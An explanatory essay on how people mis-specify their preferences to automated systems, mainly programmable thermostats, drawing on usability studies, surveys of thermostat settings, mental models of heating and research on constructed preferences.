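# When users mis-specify their own preferences to automated systems

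## What it means for a setting to misstate what its user wants

People tell automated systems what they want ahead of time by setting a temperature for the evening, writing a rule for sorting mail or typing an instruction to an AI assistant. The system then acts on that input, sometimes for months, but the input may not match what they want. Home heating is a simple example.

Suppose a household wants its house at 70°F whenever anyone is home and at 62°F when it is empty, to save fuel. They program the thermostat for 62°F from nine to five, Monday to Friday. But one member works at home on Wednesdays, which nobody considered when entering the schedule, so that person spends eight hours in a cold house every Wednesday.

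*How people use thermostats in homes* (Peffer, Pritoni and colleagues, 2011) lists the parts of a basic thermostat: a temperature sensor, a switch that controls the heating equipment, a feedback loop between the two, and a display with some means of changing the target temperature, or setpoint. The loop compares the sensor's reading with the setpoint and turns the furnace on or off, with a tolerance of about a degree either way so that the furnace does not switch constantly.

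A programmable thermostat adds a clock and a memory that stores a schedule, which is a list of times with a setpoint for each. A setback is a lower heating setpoint, or a higher cooling one, for hours when people are asleep or out. *Thermostat Interface and Usability* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) reports that newer models generally allow four periods a day but differ in how they divide the week. Some use the same schedule every day, some separate weekdays from weekends, and some allow a different schedule for each day.

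Users can also depart from the schedule in two ways that are easy to confuse. An override changes the setpoint until the next scheduled change, while a hold suspends the schedule until somebody cancels it. If the person at home on Wednesday overrides the setpoint to 70°F at nine, the house is warm until the schedule resumes at five. If that person presses hold instead, the furnace also heats the empty house on Thursday.

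A specification is whatever a user gives a system to act on, such as a setting, a schedule, a rule, a written instruction, or a reward function (a formula that scores a learning system's behaviour, and whose score the system is trained to maximise). A mis-specification is a specification whose results the user would want changed if they saw and understood them. If a household would object to its furnace running on Thursday, the setting is wrong even if the household never finds out.

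### The cost of a wrong setting

Some wrong settings do far more harm than others. A simple measure of the harm is the loss from a setting *s*:

L(*s*) = max E[U(*s′*, *c*)] − E[U(*s*, *c*)]

*c* is the set of possible circumstances, such as who is home and when. U is how good the result is by the user's own standards, and E is the average over circumstances, weighted by their probability. The maximum is taken over every setting *s′* that the device would accept. The loss is therefore the highest expected utility any available setting could give, minus the expected utility of the current setting.

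Suppose that the household loses one point for each degree-hour of deviation, whether the house is too warm or too cold, and that the house reaches each new temperature at once. Real houses lag, sometimes by a lot, but ignoring the lag keeps the arithmetic short.

| Setting | Cost on each of the four empty days | Cost on Wednesday | Average per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62°F from 9 to 17, except Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
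| 62°F from 9 to 17 every weekday | 0 | 64 | 12.8 |
| The same schedule, clock an hour slow | 16 | 64 | 25.6 |
| Permanent hold at 70°F | 64 | 0 | 51.2 |

The household's schedule leaves the house eight degrees too cold for eight hours on Wednesday, which adds up to 64 points, or an average of 12.8 a day over five days. If the clock is an hour slow, the setback runs from ten to six. On the empty days, the furnace then heats an empty house from nine to ten, and the family comes home at five to an hour of cold. Together these add 16 points on each of those days. The hold wastes 64 points on each empty day and none on Wednesday.

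These averages are also the losses if the thermostat takes a separate schedule for each day, because the best available setting then averages 0. On a cheaper model with one schedule for all weekdays, the best setting averages 12.8. The three losses fall to 0, 12.8 and 38.4, because the formula counts only what a different entry would have improved. Wednesday is as cold as before, and the household would still like it warmer, but it could not have entered a better setting.

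Much the same is true if the day at home changes unpredictably from week to week. No schedule can anticipate it, and Meier and colleagues list unpredictable hours among the reasons people find programming useless. Somebody who presses an override at ten, after one cold hour, cuts that day's penalty from 64 points to 8 and the weekday average to 1.6.

### Where the want gets lost

The forgotten Wednesday is one failure among several. Sometimes the user enters no schedule at all, and the thermostat's default serves as the specification. The rules for ENERGY STAR, the US government's efficiency label (since withdrawn from these devices), fixed the size of the default setback but let manufacturers choose its hours. A household that never changes the schedule therefore relies on a manufacturer's guess about when people go to work. That guess may suit the household, in which case the setting doesn't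 misstate what the household wants.

The user may also enter the wrong thing. The slow clock in the table is a realistic case: in one study that Peffer and colleagues mention, nearly a fifth of households reported clocks that were off by more than an hour. The typical push-button model makes such errors hard to spot because it shows one period at a time, with its start time but not its end time. On most of the models that Meier and colleagues surveyed, users could view the schedule only in editing mode, so they could change an entry while checking it. The buttons also do different things in different modes, which makes mode errors more likely. In a mode error, the user gives an input that would be right in a different mode.

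A correct entry can also fail if the user has the wrong mental model, or belief about how the device turns an input into a result. Some people have odd mental models of thermostats, but even a reasonable one can be wrong. For example, "6:00, 70°F" could mean that the furnace starts at six or that the house is warm by six. Thermostats with a recovery feature use the second meaning and start the furnace early. Meier and colleagues note that this feature is controversial, since some people enter the time they want the equipment to start and do not want to hear it before then.

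Other users understand the machine perfectly well but misjudge themselves. In 2016, the economist Douglas Bernheim described a man who must order lunch a week before a meeting. Whether he picks the salad or the sandwich may depend on whether he orders at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, or at four, when he is hungry. Setting a heating schedule for the winter also means choosing in advance. Someone who enters 62°F in a warm kitchen in October is predicting how that temperature will feel in January.

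Finally, several people may share one setting. The formula above has a single U, but each member of a household has their own. Suppose one person wants 70°F, another wants 66°F, and each loses one point per hour for every degree the setpoint is from their preferred temperature. Every setpoint from 66°F to 70°F then gives the same combined loss of four points an hour. Adding up their losses therefore doesn't identify a single best setpoint, and in practice the last person to adjust the thermostat decides it.

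A setting alone is rarely enough to tell whether it misstates what its user wants, or why. A thermostat hold at 70°F could come from someone who meant to press override, or someone who believes steady heating uses less fuel than reheating a cold house. It could also come from someone who wants 70°F all day and is content to pay for it, in which case it is no mistake.

### Ways to judge what the user wanted

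In the worked example, the household's wants were given. For a real household, someone has to find them out, and there are at least four ways to measure them: the goal the user states, the corrections the user makes later, the user's informed judgement of the result, and the user's choices among options.

Economists and lawyers have studied a closely related problem for years in their work on nudges. A nudge is a change in how options are presented, such as a new default, that steers people without taking any option away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, concedes that this test is ambiguous. It could refer to people's judgement before or after the nudge, and to their actual judgement or the one they would make with full information and no bias.

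Stated goals come first in time and are easy to collect, but they are imprecise. In a survey that Peffer and colleagues cite, 89% of homeowners called greater energy efficiency very important in improving their heating and cooling, and 68% said the same of better temperature control. A person can hold both views, and neither answer establishes how many dollars a degree is worth to them. Such answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want, in words or in reply to a survey. Bernheim points out that hypothetical choices closely track real ones but are systematically biased, probably because they have few real consequences.

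Users correct a setting after seeing its result, so turning a thermostat up from 62°F at ten on Wednesday is good evidence that 62°F was wrong. Leaving a setting alone is much weaker evidence that it was right. Sunstein imagines a woman, Mary, whose default health plan is a cheap one with thinner coverage. She likes it and keeps it. In a parallel world, her default is an expensive, comprehensive plan, and she likes and keeps that one too. Treating her failure to switch as evidence would therefore support whichever plan was the default.

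Not every correction is an improvement. A man who resolved in the morning to spend less on gas and turns the heat up at eleven at night may be repairing a bad setting or breaking a good resolution. Such conflicts are common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, 70% said yes. Bernheim warns against a general rule of favoring the earlier resolution, since people can also over-plan and regret it, and the pattern of choices doesn't show which decision was right.

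The definition of mis-specification compares a setting with the user's informed judgement, and Bernheim's account of mistakes explains the appeal of that standard. In his example, Norma must choose between a red box that holds apples and a yellow one that holds pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Had she looked inside, she would have taken the apples. Her mistake is about what the boxes contain, not about which fruit she likes. Bernheim would defer to people about the ends they care about, and about the means when they understand where those lead. A household may similarly misunderstand what a thermostat setting does, so the test is which setting it would want if it understood the effects.

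Nobody observes this judgement directly, so an analyst has to reconstruct what people would think if they saw and understood everything, and may attribute to them views they don't hold. The economist Robert Sugden, in a reply to Sunstein, holds that Thaler and Sunstein's book shifts between two readings of their test. One relies on "latent" preferences, which supposedly remain intact beneath people's errors. In a passage quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden calls that idea psychologically ungrounded. His objection has force when the informed user is purely imaginary, but less when an analyst can show people the result and ask them.

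That leaves revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices imply that the person wants, but choices can conflict. To handle such conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, roughly count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Someone who picks 68°F on some evenings and 70°F on others, with both available, has not ranked the two. If the same person never picks 62°F while at home, both rank above 62°F. Choices that rest on a misunderstanding, such as Norma's choice of the yellow box, should not count, and Bernheim would exclude them before applying the method.

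Energy saved is not one of these criteria, although governments promoted programmable thermostats to save energy and much of the research measures little else. In the worked example, the right schedule burns more fuel than the wrong one because it keeps the house warm on Wednesdays. Switching the furnace off until spring would use less fuel than either. Saving fuel matters in the example only as much as the household wants it.

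How much a household minds cold relative to wasted heat can reverse the ranking of the settings. Suppose the thermostat takes a single schedule for all weekdays, and the household minds a degree-hour of cold *w* times as much as a degree-hour of wasted heat. The setback then carries a penalty of 12.8*w* points a weekday, and the permanent hold still carries one of 51.2. If *w* is above 4, the hold is the better setting, and a household that chooses it and pays the bill has specified its wants correctly. Peffer and colleagues note that people may care about the environment and value their comfort more. An analyst may deplore that weighting but, as Bernheim argues, has no objective ground for replacing it. The harm that burning gas does to other people may justify a tax or a regulation, but it is not evidence that the household wanted something else.

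### Preferences that form when someone asks

All four yardsticks are easiest to apply if the user has a preference before anyone measures it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic collected evidence that users often do not. In their view, people frequently construct a preference while answering the question, and the form of the question influences the result. This matters for preference elicitation, which is any procedure a system uses to find out what its user wants.

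*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers compared two bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

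The leading explanation is that people attend more to the amounts of money when asked a question about money, and more to the odds when asked to choose. When experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as that explanation predicts. Reversals also occur outside gambling. Slovic describes two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose between them, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same figures with one missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

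What people want can also depend on the options they are shown. The preface to a later book of the same title, *The Construction of Preference* (2006), gives the example of shoppers who prefer a small television to a medium one, many of whom switch to the medium one when a large one is added. So a thermostat that asks for a number and one that offers three presets could lead the same person to want different temperatures. A saved setting may also far outlast the want behind it. Simon et al. (2008) found that shifts in preference that occurred while people made a decision had faded a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment.

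How much this undermines the yardsticks depends on the want. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and reports that economists eventually made the reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A cold room is familiar, and the household feels it every week, so it probably has a firm view of 62°F on a Wednesday. Judging how much gas an extra degree is worth is more like judging the casino bets. If the person at home would name 68°F on one screen and 70°F on another, the loss from the eight cold hours is between 9.6 and 12.8 points a weekday, and asking in a third way might not narrow the range.

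## Thermostat settings compared with what owners say they have set

A household that is sure it wants 70°F on Wednesdays still has to program the thermostat to do that. To study how often people succeed, researchers have used people's own answers, photographs of their thermostats and data read from the devices over a network. Hardly any of these studies recorded what the household wanted. Most measure whether the thermostat follows a schedule at all and whether its owner knows if it does.

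### Remote readings and the national survey

The largest set of readings comes from the manufacturer Carrier, which remotely checked 35,471 of its programmable thermostats in New York and California in summer 2003. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) reported that 47% were following a schedule and 53% were on hold.

With that many thermostats, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point. The bigger uncertainty is whether these homes resemble others. They were served by four utilities, two in New York and two in southern California, and 65% of the Californian thermostats were following a schedule. The New York share must therefore have been below 47%, and a different mix of the two states would have changed the overall figure. Peffer and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference between the states. The figures also come from private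 correspondence, so outsiders can't easily check how Carrier chose the homes.

The natural comparison is the Residential Energy Consumption Survey, in which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) questions a representative sample of about 4,000 households. In 2005, 60% of households with a programmable thermostat said they used it to lower the temperature on winter nights, and 45% said they did so during the day. The cooling-season answers are a closer match for Carrier's readings, which were taken in summer. In that season, 55% said they raised the setpoint both at night and during the day. This is eight points above Carrier's overall figure and ten points below its figure for California, so judged by these totals, people's reports look fairly accurate.

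The totals are a weak test, however, because they measure different things. A thermostat can follow a schedule that contains no setback if, for instance, the user enters 75°F for every period. Someone who keeps the thermostat on hold and presses the arrow every night before bed might truthfully say in a survey that they use it to change the temperature at night. Errors can also cancel out if some households claim a schedule they don't have while others have one they don't know about.

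Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Peffer and colleagues note that when the national survey added a phrase explaining what a programmable thermostat was, the number of households that said they had one fell from 44.9 million in 1997 to 25.1 million in 2001. Few people can have removed their thermostats, so roughly 20 million households had apparently either claimed a feature their thermostat lacked or failed to recognise the feature from its description.

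Reported use of thermostat schedules has shifted almost as much. According to EIA's *One in eight U.S. homes uses a programmed thermostat* (2017), more than two-thirds of households that had both central air conditioning and a programmable thermostat in 2015 did not program it. Under a third said they did, compared with 55% ten years earlier. Habits may have changed, but the survey questions also differed. The 2015 results group households by their main way of controlling the temperature, and 45% of those with central air conditioning said they picked one temperature and left it there most of the time. People may find it easier to admit they don't use a schedule when they can choose another answer that sounds sensible.

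### Photographs of the same households' thermostats

A better test compares each household's answer with its own thermostat. In late winter 2010, an organisation that weatherizes homes surveyed 20 low-income families in Wisconsin and photographed their thermostats for Meier and colleagues. Seventeen families (85%) said they used the programming features to raise or lower the temperature automatically. The photographs showed six thermostats (30%) following a schedule, nine on hold, two manual models that could not store a schedule and one switched off. The mode was not visible in the other two.

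At least nine of the 17 households that said they used programming had a thermostat that was on hold, switched off or not programmable. The number is nine if both unreadable thermostats were following a schedule and all eight households with a thermostat on a schedule said they used programming.

Twenty homes are too few for a national estimate. A 95% confidence interval around the 30% runs from about 10% to 50%, and these were poor families in one state. A photograph also shows a thermostat's setting at only one moment. A family that normally runs a schedule may have pressed hold that week because a child was ill, and its answer would still have described its habits fairly. Meier and colleagues thought people either did not understand the word "programmable" or knew very little about operating the device. Some families may also have given the answer they thought a weatherization organisation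 wanted.

Pritoni, Meier and colleagues (2015) tried the same comparison on a wider group in *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats*. In September 2010 they posted a questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid respondents 40 cents for the answers and another $2 for a readable photograph of their thermostat. To catch people who were clicking at random, they asked whether the thermostat was on the ceiling and whether it was more than a mile from the computer. After exclusions, they had 30 photographs and answers from 192 respondents in 38 states.

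| Finding | Measured from | Share | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of programmable models who did not use the programming | Answers | 39% | ±7 points |
| Thermostats on hold | Photographs | 33% | ±17 points |
| Thermostats on hold whose owner had claimed to use programs | Both | 50% | ±18 points |
| Clocks set wrong | Answers | 15% | ±5 points |
| Respondents who mistook the target temperature for the room temperature | Both | over 20% | ±14 points |

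Two of these intervals look too narrow. The 39% describes owners of programmable models, and only 42% of the 192 respondents, about 81 people, said they had one, so the interval would be about ±11 points. The 50% is based on roughly ten photographs, so its interval should be about ±31 points. About five people who had said they used their thermostat's programs had it on hold, which agrees with the Wisconsin result but adds little precision.

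The 39% includes 14% of owners who did not know where the programming settings were and 25% who knew where they were but not how to change them. Both groups had to adjust the thermostat each time they wanted a different temperature because they could not program a schedule, rather than because they had decided against one.

Peffer and colleagues cited a preliminary finding that nearly a fifth of thermostat clocks were more than an hour off. The published survey found that 15% of clocks were wrong and that half of those, or 7% to 8% of all clocks, were off by an hour or more. Pritoni and colleagues suspect that the true share of wrong clocks is higher than 15%, especially where clocks change twice a year.

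When asked to report the room temperature shown on their thermostat, more than a fifth of respondents gave the target temperature instead. The displays contribute to the confusion, since some models alternate between the two numbers and others stop showing the room temperature during a hold. Someone who mistakes the target for the room temperature will think the house has reached 70°F as soon as they set the thermostat to 70°F. If the room still feels cold, they may decide they need a higher setting.

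Many respondents were not even sure what kind of thermostat they had. The survey was for owners of programmable models, yet 58% of those who took it said theirs was manual. A photograph of one thermostat reported as manual showed a mechanical model with a setback timer, and one reported as programmable was a manual model with a digital display.

Pritoni and colleagues suggest several reasons why people misreport their settings. Owners forget settings they rarely touch, and many have trouble finding the stored schedule. They may also understate their heating temperature to please the researcher or to match what they think is normal. A more careful questionnaire might reduce this understatement, but it wouldn't help owners who can't find their schedule.

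Mechanical Turk workers are volunteers, and too few of them are elderly, poor or less educated to represent the country. Only about one respondent in six supplied a usable photograph. Those who did were probably more comfortable with gadgets than most. If so, the photographs would understate the problem, but people with puzzling thermostats might equally have been more eager to send a picture.

Some of the holds may be deliberate. In the same survey, 57% of respondents said somebody was at home nearly all the time, and those households may have little use for a daytime setback. That explanation is weaker for owners who mistakenly believe their schedule is running, since they can't have chosen the hold for its effects.

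### Why schedules are hard to enter

In another of their 2010 studies, Meier and colleagues posted a survey on Facebook, Craigslist and other sites and received 81 responses from ten states. Of the respondents, 89% said they rarely or never adjusted the thermostat to set a weekday or weekend program. But people who had entered a good schedule once and left it alone would also give that answer. The 54% who used the on/off switch at least once a week are better evidence of manual control.

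The survey also suggests some reasons. Only 19% of the thermostats had been chosen by the respondent or someone in the household, so most people had one picked by a landlord, builder or previous owner. When asked how well the thermostat confirmed their changes, 43% called the feedback poor and 19% called it good. In separate interviews with six people in Berkeley and San Francisco, many said they used a programmable thermostat as an on/off switch. One said, "I don't touch it because I don't understand it."

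To see where people got stuck, Meier and colleagues gave six volunteers two thermostats from the same manufacturer, one with buttons and one with a touchscreen. They placed these next to each volunteer's own thermostat so that the lighting and height were realistic. The volunteers were asked to set the clock, enter a weekday schedule, raise the temperature by two degrees and lower it for a two-week vacation. Raising the temperature was the easiest task. Four of the six couldn't open the cover over the programming buttons without help, and only one used the hold function correctly for the vacation. The others switched the thermostat off, changed the schedule day by day, or failed. One woman was confident she had set the clock, but she had changed Monday's wake-up time instead.

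Six people are too few to estimate a failure rate. In *Facilitating energy savings with programmable thermostats*, Peffer, Perry and colleagues (2012) ran a larger laboratory test with 31 people and five thermostats. One thermostat had buttons, three had touchscreens, and one was controlled through a web page. Each person tried two, so about a dozen people used each model. The differences between models were large enough to be clear even in such small groups.

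Turning on the heat should have been easy, since it took one to four actions. Everyone who used the web page did it within 30 seconds, but only 46% of those who used the worst model, a hybrid of touchscreen and switches, succeeded. Its heating switch was under a small cover that didn't look as if it opened. Hiding controls makes a thermostat look simpler, which may help to sell it, but a user who doesn't know that a control exists has no reason to look for it. Menus can also hide controls. On one touchscreen model, people had to press "More", "Settings" and then "Preferences" to reach the clock, and needed eight more presses to set it.

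Users also lost settings they had entered correctly, because the thermostat gave weak feedback. The hybrid model discarded a new program without warning unless the user pressed "yes" to save it. Some participants said they had finished a task when they had not. An experimenter notices this in a laboratory, but a family at home may not find out until the first cold morning, or ever, if the old schedule is close enough to the new one.

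People also struggled to read a schedule back. When the researchers asked what temperature the thermostat was set to for Thursday at 9 pm, 71% of those using the web page found the answer, the best result of the five models. On the button model, anyone who scrolled past the right period could not go back. This difficulty may explain some of the false survey answers better than forgetfulness or a wish to please, because an owner who can't read the schedule can only guess at it.

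Participants also had trouble with the vocabulary. They had to keep the house at one temperature for five days while they were away, which is what a hold does. On the hybrid model, one person succeeded, after five minutes. The word "Hold" on the screen was the button, but it looked like ordinary text. Many participants changed the setpoint for every period of every day instead of using a hold. They were unsure of the differences between a temporary override, a timed hold, a permanent hold, an "away" mode and a "vacation" mode, and some thermostats offered several of these.

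Learning the terms once would not be enough, because manufacturers use them differently. In their 2011 review, Peffer and colleagues note that features called "hold" or "recovery" work very differently from one manufacturer to the next. Even the two thermostats that Meier and colleagues tested, both from one company, used different words and icons for similar operations. Peffer and colleagues also cite a heating control, described by Boait and Rylatt in 2010, that required 28 steps to set the same heating times for every day.

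An owner who programs a thermostat once a year may be little better prepared than the people in laboratory tests, who were using the devices for the first time. Owners have months to learn, but they get little practice. Some of the people Meier and colleagues interviewed changed their schedule only once a year, and 70% of Pritoni and colleagues' respondents did not know where the manual was. The laboratory results are probably a fair guide to which designs cause trouble, but a poorer guide to how many homes end up with the wrong schedule.

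### What connected thermostats have added

All these devices are now old. *Long-term trends in connected thermostat performance* (Meier, Daken and Rainer, 2022) estimates that internet-connected thermostats are in about 30% of US and Canadian homes and make up half of annual sales. Owners can set them from a phone, and popular models learn when people are home and create a schedule automatically. The web page's success in the laboratory suggests that a larger screen removes some of the difficulty, but the 2022 paper warns that users may misunderstand the new interfaces much as they did the old ones.

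These thermostats also record their settings every few minutes, so researchers no longer need a photograph. The manufacturer ecobee lets customers donate their records. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) analysed donated records from 1,263 Californian thermostats from 2017 to 2025. Of these thermostats, 63.4% used only the three schedules that ecobee supplies (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between them. The typical setpoints in this group did not drift over the nine years and showed no visible change even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Méndez and colleagues conclude that these households accepted the factory configuration when they installed the thermostat and have not revisited it.

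That may go too far, because the analysis sorted households first by the names of their schedules, and a family can keep the name "Sleep" while changing both its temperature and its hours. Forty of the thermostats clearly belonged to such families. They used the same three names, but their median heating setpoints were about 65°F at home, 60°F asleep and 58°F away. The lack of any response in 2020 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a family that suddenly spends its days at home needs the Home setting for more hours, not a different temperature.

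An earlier study of the same programme is also evidence against the idea that most owners keep all the factory settings. In *What can connected thermostats tell us about American heating and cooling habits?*, Meier, Ueno and colleagues (2019) compared the factory temperatures with the average settings in 8,575 American homes. The factory settings heated homes to 69°F when people were home and 67°F when they were asleep. On average, owners kept their homes considerably colder than this in winter and cooled them more in summer than the factory settings would have, though they may still have kept the factory hours. Both studies can be right, since a minority of owners who made large changes could shift the average while most changed little. The average drop at night, about 1°C, likewise combines homes that never changed temperature with others that lowered it a lot.

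Méndez and colleagues also cite two analyses closer to Carrier's question. Huchuk and colleagues found in 2021 that about 60% of users in a large thermostat dataset relied on scheduling. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than half of monitored households had correctly set up their thermostat for automatic temperature control. These figures fall on either side of Carrier's 47% from 2003, but they can't show a trend because the definitions differ. Better screens do not seem to have made automatic schedules nearly universal.

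Ecobee's donors are volunteers who own one company's product. According to Méndez and colleagues, they tend to have newer and larger homes and higher incomes than other households. Neither ecobee study counted holds or asked owners what they believed they had set, so nobody has repeated the Wisconsin comparison on thousands of homes. The 2019 study discusses whether self-reported averages from a small representative sample deserve more trust than exact records from a large group of volunteers, and recommends combining the two. Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask each donor household what schedule it thinks is running and what temperatures it wants, then check both answers against the record.

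## Wrong beliefs about what a machine will do with a setting

Users who enter exactly the setting they intended can still get the wrong result if they misunderstand how the device will act on it. For example, someone who comes home to a 62°F house and wants it at 70°F might set the thermostat to 80°F to warm the house faster. But an ordinary furnace runs at a single rate, so the house reaches 70°F no sooner than it would at a setting of 70°F.

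### The thermostat as a valve

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) called the belief behind that setting the valve theory. People who hold it think a thermostat works like a tap or gas burner, where a higher setting releases heat faster. Others hold the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the house near the setpoint. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct.

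Kempton inferred both theories from interviews with Michigan residents. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, gave the clearest account of the valve theory, comparing the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. He thought a house stayed at a steady temperature because somebody had found the setting at which the heat coming in balanced the heat leaking out. In a cold house he might turn the thermostat up high and later turn it down, although he sometimes held back because it felt sinful. When he held back, his settings would have looked like those of someone who understood the device.

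To see the effect of the belief, suppose the owners of two identical houses both want 70°F. Each furnace warms its house by 4°F an hour, and each house cools by 2°F an hour when its furnace is off.

| Hours after coming home | House set to 70°F | Valve believer's house | What the valve believer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62°F | 62°F | Sets 80°F to heat the house faster |
| 2 | 70°F | 70°F | Leaves the setting at 80°F |
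| 3 | 70°F | 74°F | Feels hot and turns the setting down to 60°F |
| 6 | 70°F | 68°F | Feels cold and sets 80°F again |

At one point per degree-hour of deviation, as before, the person who believes the thermostat works like a valve loses 7 points between the second hour and the sixth. The neighbour, who has touched the thermostat once, loses none.

Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve is unlikely to discover the mistake, because the two houses warm identically for the first two hours. They turn the thermostat up and the house gets warm, as they expected. To learn that 70°F would have warmed the house just as fast, they would have to try it on another evening with similar weather and time the result. Meier and colleagues list this delay between setting and result among the obstacles to using programmable thermostats.

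Other everyday evidence seems to support the valve theory. Bill remembered that the heating vents felt hotter at higher settings. A vent does get hot after someone raises the setting in a cold room, because the furnace has just come on, and it cools after someone lowers the setting. The valve theory can't easily explain why the furnace switches itself on and off when the setting hasn't changed, but only a person who left the setting alone would notice this. Bill had noticed it at his parents' house and decided that they must have a more sophisticated thermostat.

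Recordings from New Jersey may show the two theories in practice. Princeton researchers logged the hourly thermostat settings of 26 families in identical townhouses over two years. In one house that Kempton examined, the setting usually changed when people woke, went out or came home. In another, somebody adjusted it at least hourly whenever anyone was awake, to settings between 61°F and 85°F. Kempton suspected a valve theory in the second house but had no interviews with either family, and acknowledged that an argument over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

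Kempton estimated roughly, from small samples, that between 25% and 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of 12 people interviewed in detail, two gave the theory in full and at least three gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes, 62% of residents said a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar devices the researchers had asked about first. Because the earlier questions nearly doubled the share, some of these students were probably working out a theory on the spot.

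### Why the wrong theory often works

Kempton thought the valve theory had some practical value. When the air in a cold house reaches 70°F, the walls and furniture are still cold, and so are the clothes of someone who has just come in. That person may not feel warm until the air is hotter. Setting the thermostat high can therefore make them comfortable sooner, provided they remember to turn it down afterwards.

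The valve theory also leads people to conclude, correctly, that a higher setting uses more fuel, even though Bill was wrong to imagine that it opens a valve wider. In steady conditions, a house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between its indoor and outdoor temperatures. When it is 30°F outside, keeping a house at 70°F takes about 25% more heat than keeping it at 62°F, because the differences are 40 and 32 degrees.

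People with the feedback theory can misjudge whether turning the heat down at night saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no saving in turning it down to 55°F, because the furnace would burn more fuel bringing everything in the house back up to 65°F. Reheating does take fuel, but he missed that the furnace had burned less while the house was cooling. If a house starts and ends the night at the same temperature, the heat supplied must equal the heat lost. A cooler house loses less heat, so the setback saves fuel if the furnace's efficiency is constant.

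This man could operate his thermostat correctly and still choose the wrong schedule. If he wants to spend as little as possible and doesn't mind a cold house at night, he mis-specifies his preferences by setting a constant 65°F, and a better screen would only help him enter that setting. Kempton worried that persuading everyone of the feedback theory could spread this mistake and increase energy use overall.

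### Three beliefs in a survey

Pritoni and colleagues tested related beliefs with true-or-false questions in their Mechanical Turk survey. Their main results put the shares who agreed with each statement as follows, with a margin of about seven points either way:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A higher setting heats the house faster | 39% |
| The thermostat directly controls the temperature of the air coming out of the system | 62% |
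| Turning the heat down at night or in an empty house uses more energy than keeping it constant | 36% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 36% for the first belief, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The answers are a less reliable guide to what people believe than that margin implies, because someone with no opinion has an even chance of agreeing with a true-or-false statement.

Pritoni and colleagues interpret the 62% as further evidence that people think of a thermostat as a valve. But someone who consistently thought this way would also agree that a higher setting heats the house faster, and at least 23% of respondents accepted the second statement while rejecting the first. Kempton suspected that most people combine the valve and feedback theories. He attributes another possibility to the education researcher Andrea diSessa: people have no single theory and use whatever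 familiar idea seems to fit.

People can also turn a thermostat up for faster heat without believing that it works like a valve. In a passage quoted in *Heating debate*, the design researcher Don Norman pairs the valve theory with a timer theory, in which the thermostat controls how much of the time the heater runs. Someone who holds the timer theory may know that the furnace has only one speed and still set the thermostat to maximum.

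Pritoni and colleagues present all three statements as energy myths, though they acknowledge exceptions. Peffer and colleagues note that high-efficiency equipment often has two stages, and that the controls respond to the gap between the actual and target temperatures. With such equipment, a setting of 80°F may turn on the stronger stage and heat the house faster.

The belief about setbacks can also be true in homes with heat pumps. A heat pump moves heat in from outdoors and may deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Many have a backup electric heater that delivers only one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, and a large jump in the setpoint can switch it on. Suppose a house needs 40 kilowatt-hours of heat to stay at 70°F overnight, but only 36 with a deep setback. Holding the temperature steady with the heat pump alone uses about 13.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity.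 If the backup heater supplies 8 of the 36 during the morning recovery, the total rises to about 17.3, so the house uses 10% less heat but 30% more electricity. The setback here uses more electricity whenever the backup supplies over 2 kilowatt-hours.

Meier and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Bouchelle, Parker and Anello when discussing higher energy use among heat-pump owners who relied on programmable thermostats. Scoring the third statement as false for everyone in a survey would therefore mark some of these owners wrong when they are right about their own homes.

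### Gaps, misuse and modes

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman explains more generally why people struggle with machines. He describes a gulf of execution, between what people want to do and the actions a machine allows, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the machine has done and what people can perceive and understand of it. The laboratory volunteers who couldn't find the heating switch were stuck at the gulf of execution. Someone who believes the dial works like a valve can easily turn it, but then faces the gulf of evaluation because there is no quick way to tell what the dial did.

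How people use a machine also depends on how much they trust it. In a 1997 paper on human use of automation, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined "misuse" as relying on automation too much and "disuse" as neglecting automation that would help. By these definitions, much of what Pritoni and colleagues call the misuse of programmable thermostats is disuse, since the owner never uses the schedule. A family that assumes its schedule is running and never checks would be misusing the thermostat. A thermostat on permanent hold could be either, depending on whether its owner gave up on the schedule or believes it is still running.

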